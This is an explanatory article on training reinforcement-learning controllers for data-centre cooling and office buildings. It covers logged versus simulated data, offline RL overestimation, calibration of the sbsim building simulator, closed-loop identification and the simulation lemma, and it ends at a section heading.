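# Training infrastructure controllers on simulated and logged data, and what happens when the simulator is wrong

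## Why train on simulated data when the plant has years of records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have applied it to cooling plant, heating, traffic signals and power grids. Most of that training happens in a simulator, a computer model that predicts how the plant would respond to each action. A large modern plant also stores readings from hundreds or thousands of sensors every few minutes, often going back years. But those records usually come from one way of running the plant, and a controller has to run it differently to do better.

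### A server hall cooled by fans

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the cooling of a hall in a commercial data centre in China as a reinforcement learning problem. Air-cooling units line the sides of the hall. Each unit has a fan, which blows air over a coil of cold water and on to the servers, and a valve, which sets how much cold water flows through the coil. The *state* is the current set of sensor readings: the temperatures in the cold aisles (where servers draw in air) and the hot aisles (where they blow it out), the temperature of the arriving water, and the servers' electrical load. The *action* is the set of fan speeds and valve openings for the next few minutes. The *reward* is a number that the program computes after each step. It falls as the fans draw more power and as a cold aisle's temperature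 rises past its limit. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slow fans use very little power, and without the temperature limit the best plan would be to switch the fans off.

Some designers keep the safety limit out of the reward. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran the chillers of two large sites with a program that first discarded every action likely to break a limit, then ranked the rest by energy use.

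A *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps what the sensors show to the next action. Most halls already have one, typically a set of simple feedback loops that engineers tuned by hand. Reinforcement learning looks for a better one, and "better" has an exact meaning. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

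The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Looking ahead matters in cooling because turning the fans down saves power at once, but the aisles take time to warm. A policy based only on rewards in the next few minutes would turn the fans down every time.

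### Trial and error on live equipment

A controller that learns by trial and error on a real plant will make mistakes there. In a data centre, these can cause overheating and server shutdowns, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) moved all training into models of the plant. The consequences are worse on a power grid. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) describe a program that does not yet have the right delay times for the grid's breakers. If it toggles several in quick succession, it can cause a short circuit, which can lead to a fire or a blackout.

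Even if a plant could survive a controller's errors, training on it would be slow. Luo and colleagues took one reading every five minutes, or around 300 samples a day, and a million steps at that pace would take more than nine years. A simulator isn't limited to that pace, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), training runs for building controllers often use simulated data equal to several years of operation. However, few of those controllers have reached real buildings. Owners who have adopted advanced control mostly use model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising over a model's forecast.

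Operators can sometimes permit gentle exploration on a live plant, and the resulting data can be very useful. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe varying fan speeds and valve openings at random for three hours on a live server floor at Google, within a safe range and with a cap on the size of each change. They fitted one model to those three hours and another to a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data. The model fitted to the three hours kept temperatures and pressures closer to target and, under comparable conditions, did so at a lower cost for fan power and water. But they took the safe range from the plant's history, so this kind of exploration stays close to conditions in which the plant has already operated.

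### What a log of one controller leaves out

The week of records did worse than three hours of random exploration because it had poorer *coverage*, meaning it contained a narrower range of states and actions. *Logged data* are recorded sequences of sensor readings, actions and outcomes from the real plant, and the *behaviour policy* is whatever controller or team of operators chose those actions. If the fans in the hall always ran between 75 and 85 per cent of full speed, the log cannot show what would happen at 50 per cent, and another ten years of the same operation would not help.

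Real logs resemble the invented one. In the hall that Zhan and colleagues studied, several fans ran at almost constant speed for long stretches. *BuilDyn* (2026) reports a cleaner test on a simulated building, which counted the combinations of indoor temperature and heating signal that occurred over a year. Under two standard heating controllers, the building stayed within a narrow range of these combinations because only the weather and the occupants caused any variation.

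Luo and colleagues had just under a year of records from a fully deterministic, rule-based controller that had repeated many of its actions throughout. Neural networks trained on these records often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. Their prediction error looked fine because the actions in the log hardly varied, but the networks were close to useless for control, since a controller has to compare actions. Lazic and colleagues describe a related problem. The existing controllers held the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water, so a model could learn the offset and miss the effects of the fans and valves.

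Records with only a little accidental variation in the settings can be enough to fit a simple model. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a residential trial, occupants regularly lowered the thermostat at night, which provided enough variation to fit the predictive controller's model. The reinforcement-learning controller had to learn from a period when the settings were mostly constant, which probably made learning harder.

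The log can also be misleading about actions it does contain, if the operators acted on something that no sensor recorded. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives a small example with two actions. The better action succeeds half the time in easy conditions and a quarter of the time in hard ones, while the worse action succeeds a third and a sixth of the time. If an operator who can see the conditions uses the better action only when they are hard and the worse one only when they are easy, a log that omits the conditions will show a success rate of one quarter for the better action and one third for the worse, however much data is collected this way.

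### Learning from the log alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged data, with no trials on the real system. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as answering "what if" questions, because the new policy must act differently to beat the behaviour policy (the one that produced the log), and the log does not show what would have happened if it had.

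The way this fails is specific. Many algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. For each logged step, training pushes $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state in the log. The state $s'$ really occurred. The action $a'$ may never have. The maximum runs over every possible fan speed, including 50 per cent, for which the network has only a guess. Some guesses come out too low and others too high, and the maximum selects the high ones. The inflated number then enters the target for the state before, and for the one before that. In live training the mistake would correct itself: the controller would try 50 per cent, the aisle would heat up, and the estimate would drop. A fixed log allows no such test, so the errors build up with each round of training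 and the policy heads for exactly the actions whose value the network has most exaggerated.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls the result "gross value overestimation" and says that more data or the standard stabilising techniques from live training reduce it only slightly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the errors are largest for the actions the network is least certain about, and proposes computing the targets from more familiar actions.

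Most remedies hold the new policy close to the behaviour policy, or mark down the value of *out-of-distribution* actions, those unlike anything in the log. This makes training stable, but as Levine and colleagues point out, the behaviour policy and everything near it may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. In the hall, a controller that must stay within the recorded range can at best slow the fans from 80 to 75 per cent, which saves about 18 per cent of their power. Slowing them to 50 per cent might save three quarters, but nobody can tell from the log whether the servers would overheat.

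A controller trained only on logs can sometimes get past this ceiling. Zhan and colleagues trained one without a simulator, and it saved energy in a working data centre. They built time-reversal symmetry, a property of the underlying physical laws, into their model to steady its behaviour outside the recorded range. The controller got past the ceiling because they added knowledge of physics that the log did not contain, and a simulator is the more common way to add such knowledge.

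### Physics-based, learned and hybrid simulators

A *physics-based simulator* is a model of the plant built from physical equations, with some constants fitted to data. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes one in which engineers enter the building's geometry, materials, equipment efficiencies and control strategies, along with time series for the weather, server load and setpoint schedules. The simulator then uses differential equations to calculate the resulting temperatures, pressures and energy use. Such a model needs little operating history, so Meta can use it for a data centre that has only just opened, but it takes a lot of engineering. Luo and colleagues, who had no accurate simulator of their chiller plant, thought this work was hard to justify for an older building without an existing model, unless its owners were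 already planning major upgrades.

A *learned simulator* is a statistical model, usually a neural network, that engineers train on logged data to predict the plant's next state. Engineers can build one without drawings or thermodynamic equations, but they need varied logs. If the logged fans ran only between 75 and 85 per cent, the network has no better basis than the log for predicting what happens at 50 per cent. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, name this as the main weakness of the approach. *BuilDyn* addresses it by generating training data with deliberately varied heating signals, which covered far more of the conditions that a reinforcement-learning controller encounters as it learns.

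Hybrid simulators combine the two, using physics where engineers trust the equations and fitted networks elsewhere. The tropical data-centre study used networks to predict the temperature and humidity of the supply air, and thermodynamics to compute the power of the cooling coils. A hybrid needs some physical knowledge as well as a reasonable log, and its controller can still fail if it trains on too little data. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the heat sources inside a building changed, and the researchers retrained both the hybrid model and the controller on data from after the change. One afternoon the temperature rose above its setpoint and the controller shut the cooling off. The researchers kept the same simulator and retrained the controller on all the historical data, and the fault disappeared.

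### Using the simulator and the log together

Most commonly, engineers use the log only to build the simulator. They adjust the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the measured data, a step known as *calibration*, and then train the policy entirely in simulation. In the tropical data-centre project, the researchers collected records from the plant, used them to fit and validate their models, and trained the controller in those models. They planned to connect it to real equipment only after this training. Goldfeder and colleagues offer a similar approach for office buildings. The log is not used after calibration, so the policy can learn any errors that remain in the simulator.

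The log can also supply starting points for *rollouts*, the sequences of steps produced by running a policy in a simulator. Meta takes a state from its historical records, samples many actions, uses the simulator to predict the next state and reward for each, and trains the policy on the actions that scored best. The idea goes back to Dyna, a 1991 algorithm by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which added one-step predictions from previously seen states to an ordinary learning method. Each rollout then starts from a real state, and a short one has little time to drift from reality. Dyna-style methods can also update the model; *Counter-Dyna* (2026) describes them as alternating between refitting the building model and refitting the controller.

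Finally, the policy can train on a mixture of real and simulated transitions. Linial and colleagues point out that logged steps come from the true plant but cover little of it, while simulated steps can cover any conditions but may be wrong. Meta, for example, simulated conditions its data centres had not yet experienced. It is difficult to decide how much a simulated step should count relative to a recorded one.

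### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

*Simulator mismatch* is any difference between the simulator and the real system that affects how a policy performs. Many papers call it the sim-to-real gap. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap as a difference between two scores for the same policy:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

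Here $\psi$ is any performance measure, applied the same way on both sides. They trace the gap to four sources, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses the same four.

One difference between a simulator and a real plant is that the simulator usually gives the policy the exact state, while real sensors are noisy, sparse and sometimes wrong. Luo and colleagues plotted the temperature of the water leaving a single running chiller against the temperature in the pipe it fed. The two readings should have agreed, but they had drifted apart, and then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors.

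Simulated equipment also tends to carry out commands instantly and exactly, whereas real valves and breakers take time to respond. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues controlled, the management system ran safety checks that could alter a command before it reached the machine.

The same action taken from the same state can also lead to different results in the simulator and the plant. The simulator's equations may be too simple, or the plant may have changed since the simulator was calibrated. For example, scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and a cleaning restores it at once.

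Last, the reward that the simulator computes may omit something the operators care about. Goldfeder and colleagues score comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and acknowledge that indoor air quality is missing. Luo and colleagues had to work out 83 constraints with the facility managers, who could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to write the rules down.

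The gap $G(\pi)$ also depends on the policy. For a simulator of the fan-cooled hall, the gap might be almost zero for the old controller, which kept the fans near 80 per cent and produced the records, but very large for a new controller that runs them at 50 per cent.

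## How is a simulator fitted to a real building, and what can the fit not show?

Google (2024) released sbsim, an open-source simulator of office buildings, with six years of sensor records from three of its own buildings, so that other researchers could develop controllers with them. Sbsim is now part of the Smart Buildings Control Suite, which Goldfeder and colleagues have extended to eleven buildings in North America. They describe the calibration in enough detail to show how well the simulator fits one building and where the fit goes wrong.

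### A floor plan cut into boxes

The simulator divides each floor into a grid of *control volumes*. These are boxes that reach from floor to ceiling, some containing air and others wall, and each has a single temperature. For every box and every five-minute step, the program solves an energy balance:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta t}{Mc}\Big(Q_{ext} + \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i\Big)$$

$Q_1$ to $Q_4$ are the heat flows through the four sides. $Q_{ext}$ is the heat that the ventilation delivers, which is zero unless the box contains an air outlet. $M$ is the mass of the box, $c$ is its heat capacity (the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree), and $\Delta T$ is the temperature change over the time step $\Delta t$. Inside the building, heat flows between neighbouring boxes in proportion to their temperature difference and the conductivity of the material. At an outside wall, the flow depends on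 the temperature difference between the wall and the outdoor air, multiplied by a convection coefficient that represents the wind. Since each box's temperature depends on its neighbours', the program repeats the calculation across the grid until no temperature changes by more than 0.01 °C.

Some of the simulator's physics is crude. It ignores heat passing between floors, so it can treat each floor as a two-dimensional problem. Air currents are hard to model, so it approximates them by randomly swapping boxes of air within the same zone (a room or group of rooms with its own air supply). The original version also left out radiation, including the sun's warming of rooms and the heat walls lose to the night sky. Goldfeder and colleagues accepted these simplifications for speed. They estimated that training might need 500,000 steps, which would take almost three days even at half a second per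 step.

A controller in sbsim chooses temperature setpoints for the hot water leaving the boiler and the air leaving the central air handler. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), a study of training data in sbsim, gives ranges of about 37 to 82 °C for the water and 12 to 27 °C for the air. The controller cannot switch the system off, so the building always uses some energy. Local control loops then adjust the valves and dampers in each zone, which sometimes increases energy use later. For example, cooler water saves gas immediately, but the zones may then need more air, so the fans use more electricity.

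Setting up the simulator for a new building takes little work. An image-processing program turns the blueprints into a grid and finds the walls, and a technician marks the position of each heating and ventilation device. One technician finished a two-storey office with 173 devices in Mountain View, California, in under three hours. The blueprints don't show how readily the walls store or conduct heat, so those constants come from calibration.

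### Replaying three days in July

To judge a set of constants, Goldfeder and colleagues replay part of the building's log. They set the simulated temperatures to the measured ones at some starting moment, then run the simulator for $N$ steps with the same control actions that the real building used. The error is the average gap between real and simulated temperatures over all $Z$ zones and all $N$ steps:

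$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left|T_{real,t,z} - T_{sim,t,z}\right|\right]$$

Calibration is a search for the constants that make $\epsilon$ small. The researchers used records from Monday 10 July to Wednesday 12 July 2023. An optimisation program tried 4,000 combinations of values for nine constants against the first two days of records. This took a week on 200 processors. They kept the third day's records for testing.

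On the two tuning days, calibration reduced the error from 1.971 to 0.717 °C. On the third day, which the search had never used, it reduced the error by about two thirds, from 1.618 to 0.566 °C. The calibrated simulator's error was lower on the third day because it ran for 24 hours instead of 48 and had less time to drift, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the simulator does better on new data.

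That day was an easy test, though, because it came straight after the tuning days, in the same week of summer and under the same controller. Goldfeder and Sipple (2023) tested an earlier calibration on harder data in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control*. They tuned the simulator on six hours of data starting at 1:40 in the morning. After six simulated hours, the error was 0.64 °C on the tuning data, 0.63 °C for the same hours of the next night, and 1.18 °C for the following afternoon. The median error was close to zero at night but almost 1 °C in the afternoon, so the simulator had become biased as well as less accurate. Sunlight probably explains part of this, since the simulator didn't model it.

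### What the average leaves out

Averaging the error over a day can make the simulator look more accurate than it is, because each test starts from the measured temperatures and the simulator has hardly drifted an hour later. Goldfeder and Sipple used a stricter measure, counting only the error at the last step.

The average also does not show where in the building the errors are. An error of 0.57 °C could mean that every room is off by about half a degree, or that one room in ten is off by 5 °C and the rest are nearly perfect. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore mapped the errors at the end of the held-out day. The errors were small across much of the building, but the simulator was too cold in a ring around the edge and too warm in large parts of the interior, at least on the first floor. They infer that simulated heat crosses the outside walls too quickly and moves too slowly within the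 building. The simulated temperatures also followed the daily cycle less closely than the real ones.

The tuned constants are further evidence of the same problem. The search settled on a convection coefficient of 357 watts per square metre per degree, more than the weather could justify. The researchers think this was probably making up for the missing radiation. A real building radiates heat to the sky at night, and a simulator without that process can match the cooling only by losing more heat to the outdoor air. This can work for a few similar days, but on a cold, sunny day the simulated building would get too cold, because it would lose too much heat to the air while the real building gained heat from the sun.

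Comparing the two calibrations shows that the constants themselves can mean little. Both were for a two-storey office in Mountain View, though the papers give different floor areas.

| Constant | Range searched | Goldfeder and Sipple | Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside convection coefficient (W/m²/K) | 5 to 800 | 800 | 357 |
| Outside wall conductivity (W/m/K) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
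| Inside wall conductivity (W/m/K) | 5 to 800 | 780 | 5 |
| Inside wall density (kg/m³) | 0.5 to 1,500 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| Inside wall heat capacity (J/kg/K) | 500 to 1,500 | 500 | 1,499 |

In the 2023 calibration, the inside walls were lighter than air and conducted heat almost twice as well as copper. In the later one they were heavy, and a cubic metre of wall stored about 9,000 times as much heat per degree as in the 2023 calibration. Both papers say that the tuned densities, heat capacities and conductivities plausibly match common building materials, which is hard to reconcile with these values. Most of the values are also at the edge of the search range, which suggests that a wider range would have produced more extreme ones. Yet both simulators reproduced measured temperatures to within about 0.6 °C. Their constants are better read as a combination that happened to fit those hours than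 as measurements of a building.

A more basic gap is that the calibration error counts only temperatures. Two of the three parts of the reward, energy cost and carbon emissions, depend on energy figures that the calibration never compared with the building's meters. The controller that Goldfeder and colleagues trained scored −11.9 over two simulated days, against −12.9 for the building's existing rules, an improvement of 8 per cent. It burned more gas but saved enough electricity to lower carbon emissions overall. Whether that trade would also be an improvement in the real building depends on the energy figures that the calibration left out.

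Researchers have since added some of the missing physics. In *Tensorized Interior Radiative Heat Transfer*, Ham and Kim (2025) added the radiation that interior surfaces exchange with each other. In *Tensorized Radiative Heat Transfer for a Scalable and Calibrated Building Energy Simulator*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026) added sunlight, heat exchange with the sky and the ground, and the heat that furniture and floor slabs store. They report validation against established simulation tools in the abstract, but the test they describe compares the simulator with a second program they wrote to solve the same equations. The two agreed to five significant figures on a small two-zone floor plan. This is good evidence that the code is correct, but it cannot show that the equations describe a real office. They leave a comparison with EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's detailed building simulator,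 to future work. It would also be worth repeating the July calibration with radiation included, to see whether the convection coefficient falls to a believable value.

### A neural network that cannot get the direction wrong

The suite also contains a learned simulator, a neural network with some physics built into its structure. It predicts a room's next temperature from separate estimates of the heat that enters it:

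$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f_A\big(f_B(u_t) + f_E(x_t, w_t) + f_{adj}(x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the room's temperature, $u_t$ is the heating or cooling, and $w_t$ stands for outside influences such as weather, sunlight and occupancy. Three small networks estimate the heat from the equipment ($f_B$), the effect of the outside influences ($f_E$) and the heat from adjacent rooms ($f_{adj}$). A fourth, $f_A$, turns the total into a change in temperature. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the network's parameters so that more heating always raises later temperatures and more cooling lowers them. They also force the heat that leaves one room to equal the heat that enters its neighbour.

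The researchers trained the network on up to a year and a half of records from one of the buildings. On an example day, its predictions over 24 hours were off by about 0.3 °C on average. Because a model can predict temperatures well and still respond wrongly to a controller, they also added extra heating or cooling at each step, checked whether the predicted temperature moved in the right direction, and added up any violations. The total was zero, which the restriction on the parameters guarantees.

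For comparison, the researchers trained an LSTM, a standard type of neural network for sequences, without physical restrictions. It predicted that extra cooling would make the room warmer, so a controller trained on it would learn to turn on the cooling when the room needed heat.

### Two models that fit one log perfectly

An error like this need not come from a shortage of data or a badly designed network. It can come from the log itself, as a small example shows. Let $s$ be the difference between a room's temperature and its setpoint, and let $a$ be the amount of heating, with negative values for cooling. Suppose that the difference one step later is

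$$s' = \alpha s + \beta a$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the difference that would remain if the equipment did nothing, and $\beta$ is the effect of one unit of heating. Suppose also that the existing controller always sets $a = -0.5s$, so it cools in proportion to how much too warm the room is. Every step in the log then obeys

$$s' = (\alpha - 0.5\beta)\,s$$

The log determines only the number in brackets. If that number is 0.8, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$ fit perfectly, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.4$ fit equally well, because 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. More records would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

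Suppose a new controller reacts eleven times as strongly, with $a = -5.5s$. In the first model, each step multiplies the difference by 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2. A room that starts 1 °C too warm is 0.2 °C too cold one step later, then 0.04 °C too warm, and soon settles. In the second model, the factor is 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2. The room swings to 1.2 °C too cold, then 1.44 °C too warm, and after ten steps it is more than 6 °C from its setpoint. An engineer who trained the controller in the first model would see excellent results, but if the second model were the true one, the temperature swings in the real building would keep growing.

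Replaying the log does not help. If nothing disturbs the room, both models reproduce the logged temperatures exactly, for any number of steps. If there are random disturbances, the replay test can favour a wrong model. For example, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = -1.6$ also satisfy $\alpha - 0.5\beta = 0.8$, but in this model heating cools the room. Because the logged action is always −0.5 times the real temperature difference, the model can use it to correct its prediction at every step. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.2, the true model accumulates errors from past disturbances during the replay, and over a long run its typical error is more than twice that of the wrong model. The LSTM may have learned something similar, since a building's cooling usually runs hardest when its rooms are warmest.

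Engineers who fit models to working plants have long known about this problem, which they call closed-loop identification because the controller's actions depend on the same measurements that the model has to predict. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) describes the problem in industrial heat exchangers, where constants that an engineer could find with the controller disconnected may be impossible to find with it running. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) treats building data as informative only if they can distinguish between any two different models, which the data in the example can't do.

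### Nudging the building, and ruling out bad physics

The most direct remedy is to vary the action slightly, for reasons that have nothing to do with the temperature. If the controller adds a small random nudge $d$, so that $a = -0.5s + d$, the next difference becomes

$$s' = 0.8s + \beta d$$

The action's effect now has its own term. A one-unit nudge shifts the temperature by 0.2 °C in the first model and 0.4 °C in the second.

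The nudges can be much smaller than that if there are enough of them. If random disturbances move the room by about 0.1 °C per step and the controller nudges the heating up or down by a tenth of a unit each time, the uncertainty in $\beta$ after $n$ steps is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 400 steps, or about 33 hours at five minutes each, it is 0.05, which is enough to tell 0.2 from 0.4. Each nudge moves the temperature by only a few hundredths of a degree, too little for occupants to notice. Nudges twice as large would give the same precision in a quarter of the time. Google's three-hour experiment with random fan and valve settings used the same principle.

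Larger tests need more care because they use energy, may disturb occupants and can wear out equipment, as *Self-Excitation* (2015) points out. *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* (2016) describes one on a floor with six zones. Starting at 8 a.m., the researchers set the airflow to maximum in one zone, minimum in its neighbours and random levels in the rest. They held each setting for two hours because the building warmed and cooled slowly, then moved on to the next zone. They ran the tests at weekends, when occupants would not affect the measurements and the temperature could go outside its usual limits. The tests therefore don't show how the building behaves when it is full, which is when a controller has to work.

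Some logs contain enough variation without a special test. If operators changed the controller in the example to $a = -0.3s$ for a few weeks, the factor in the log would be 0.84 under the first model and 0.88 under the second, so the records from the two periods together would distinguish the models. Setpoint changes can help in the same way. A log may also contain enough information if the controller is more complicated, for example if it responds to older readings as well as the current one. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) sets out conditions under which records are informative even with a constant setpoint and no added nudges. Checking a log for such variation is therefore worthwhile before disturbing the plant.

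Physical constraints are the other remedy, and they do not disturb the live plant. The neural network's rule that heating must warm the room requires $\beta$ to be positive. This excludes the model with $\beta = -1.6$, but it cannot distinguish the stable case from the unstable one, because 0.2 and 0.4 are both positive. To distinguish them, an engineer needs to know roughly how large the parameters are. Suppose the walls' construction implies that an unheated room loses between 5 and 15 per cent of its temperature difference each step. Then $\alpha$ lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and the log's 0.8 restricts $\beta$ to between 0.1 and 0.3. The new controller's factor therefore lies between −0.7 and 0.3, and the controller is stable across that whole range.

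How well a constraint of this kind works depends on the knowledge used to set it. The ranges that limited the search in sbsim were also physical constraints, but they allowed inside walls that conduct heat better than copper. The lowest conductivity in the range was 5 watts per metre per degree, several times that of ordinary concrete, so the search could not have found a realistic value for an inside wall.

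### Results so far come from the simulator

In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in sbsim on two weeks of July weather. They then tested the controllers on two-week periods starting in August, September, October and November, and both beat the building's existing schedule in every period. This is a fair test of whether a controller trained in summer can cope with autumn weather, but it does not test the simulator, because the same simulated building was used for both training and scoring. The researchers acknowledge that the gains depend on how faithful the simulator is. Part of the gain also came from a weak baseline, since even fixed weekly settings, made by averaging one controller's actions, beat the existing schedule.

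Goldfeder and colleagues report no results from deploying a policy trained this way in the suite's buildings, although they mention initial live trials on the project's website. The next large test, the Smart Buildings Challenge, will also begin in simulation. It is one of the competitions at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*, give entrants six simulated buildings and weather from five places to train on. They score each policy on six other buildings, with weather from five other places, for 30 simulated days in each combination. Comfort counts for 60 per cent of the score, and energy cost and carbon emissions for 20 per cent each.

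Entrants cannot do well by memorising one building, which is an improvement on most earlier work. But a random generator produces all twelve buildings without using records from real ones, and they all run on the same simulator. If the simulator's equations leave something out, it is missing from both the training and test buildings, and a policy that benefits from the omission will keep its high score. The final deadline is 15 January 2027, and the organisers plan to try the winning policies afterwards at four real sites.

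## How does a simulator's error become a bad decision on the real plant?

A simulator's errors do harm first by making each policy's score somewhat wrong, and again when training chooses a policy by those scores. Theoretical results give upper bounds on the harm at both points. They also help explain how a simulator that matches logged temperatures to within a few hundredths of a degree can produce a controller that overheats a server hall.

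### From one wrong step to a wrong score

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the *simulation lemma* in 2002. It takes one fixed policy and limits the difference between its value on the plant and its value in the simulator. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

$$|V_{real}(s) - V_{sim}(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,R_{max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

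The policy's value from state $s$ is $V_{real}(s)$ on the plant and $V_{sim}(s)$ in the simulator. Each reward lies between 0 and $R_{max}$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The largest error in the simulated reward, over all states and actions, is $\varepsilon_R$.

$\varepsilon_P$ is the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions. The error for a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's and the plant's probabilities for each possible next state. For example, if a chiller trips with probability 0.010 on the plant and 0.005 in the simulator, the probabilities of "trips" and "keeps running" each differ by 0.005, so the error is 0.01.

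The proof starts from the fact that a state's value is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Writing this for the plant and for the simulator, with $a$ as the policy's action in $s$, and subtracting gives

$$V_{real}(s) - V_{sim}(s) = \big[R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)\big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\big]V_{real}(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\big[V_{real}(s') - V_{sim}(s')\big]$$

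where $R$ and $P$ are the plant's rewards and probabilities, and $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are the simulator's. The reward bracket is at most $\varepsilon_R$. In the middle sum, every value lies between 0 and $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The probability differences add up to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from every value changes nothing. No value is then further than $R_{max}/(2(1-\gamma))$ from zero, and the middle term is at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P R_{max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. The last term is at most $\gamma\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state. Therefore

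$$\Delta \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_P R_{max}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta$$

and moving $\gamma\Delta$ to the left and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the lemma.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_P = 0.01$, $R_{max} = 1$ and no reward error, the value error is at most $0.99 \times 0.01 / (2 \times 0.01^2) = 49.5$. No policy can score more than 100, so a simulator that misplaces half of one per cent of the probability at each step could get a policy's value wrong by almost half the maximum.

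$1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. Here it is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours at five minutes each. It enters squared because the simulator can predict the wrong plant state at any of about 100 steps, and each wrong state can change the rewards of about 100 later steps. An error in a reward doesn't affect later steps, so the horizon enters only once. An error of 0.01 in every reward therefore shifts the total by at most 1. With a horizon of 10 steps, the limit for the same $\varepsilon_P$ falls to 0.45 out of 10. This is why many methods run only short rollouts in a learned simulator, often fewer than ten steps.

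### A tighter limit, and how bad the worst case is

The lemma overcounts. It assumes that the simulator misplaces a fresh 0.5 per cent of all the probability at every step, even though some of it has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, count only the share that is still on course, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^t$. With $R_{max} = 1$, their limit is

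$$|V_{real}(s) - V_{sim}(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

In the worked case this gives 33.1 instead of 49.5. The difference is larger for less accurate simulators. At $\varepsilon_P = 0.1$ the old formula gives 495, which is useless on a scale of 100, and the new one gives 83.2.

Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches this limit, so it cannot be tightened without further information about the simulator. In their case, a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it stops. It runs forever in one model, while in the other it stops with probability 0.005 at each step and never restarts. Its value is 100 in the first model and 66.9 in the second. If the simulator is the model without stops, it omits a fault that occurs about once every 200 steps, or 17 hours.

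This error is more harmful than most simulator errors because it is always in the same direction, leads to the worst possible state and can never be undone. In a building, errors partly cancel, and a room that got too warm cools down again. The lemma gives the maximum harm possible for a given $\varepsilon_P$, and the usual harm is much smaller.

It is also hard to find out what $\varepsilon_P$ is, because it is a maximum over every state and action, including those that the plant has never been in. Luo, Xu and colleagues therefore give a second version, which uses the average error on the logged data. The price is an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy:

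$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this term alone exceeds 100 when the divergence is above about 0.00001. The second version therefore guarantees nothing about a controller that runs the plant in a noticeably new way.

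### Simulators that predict a single number

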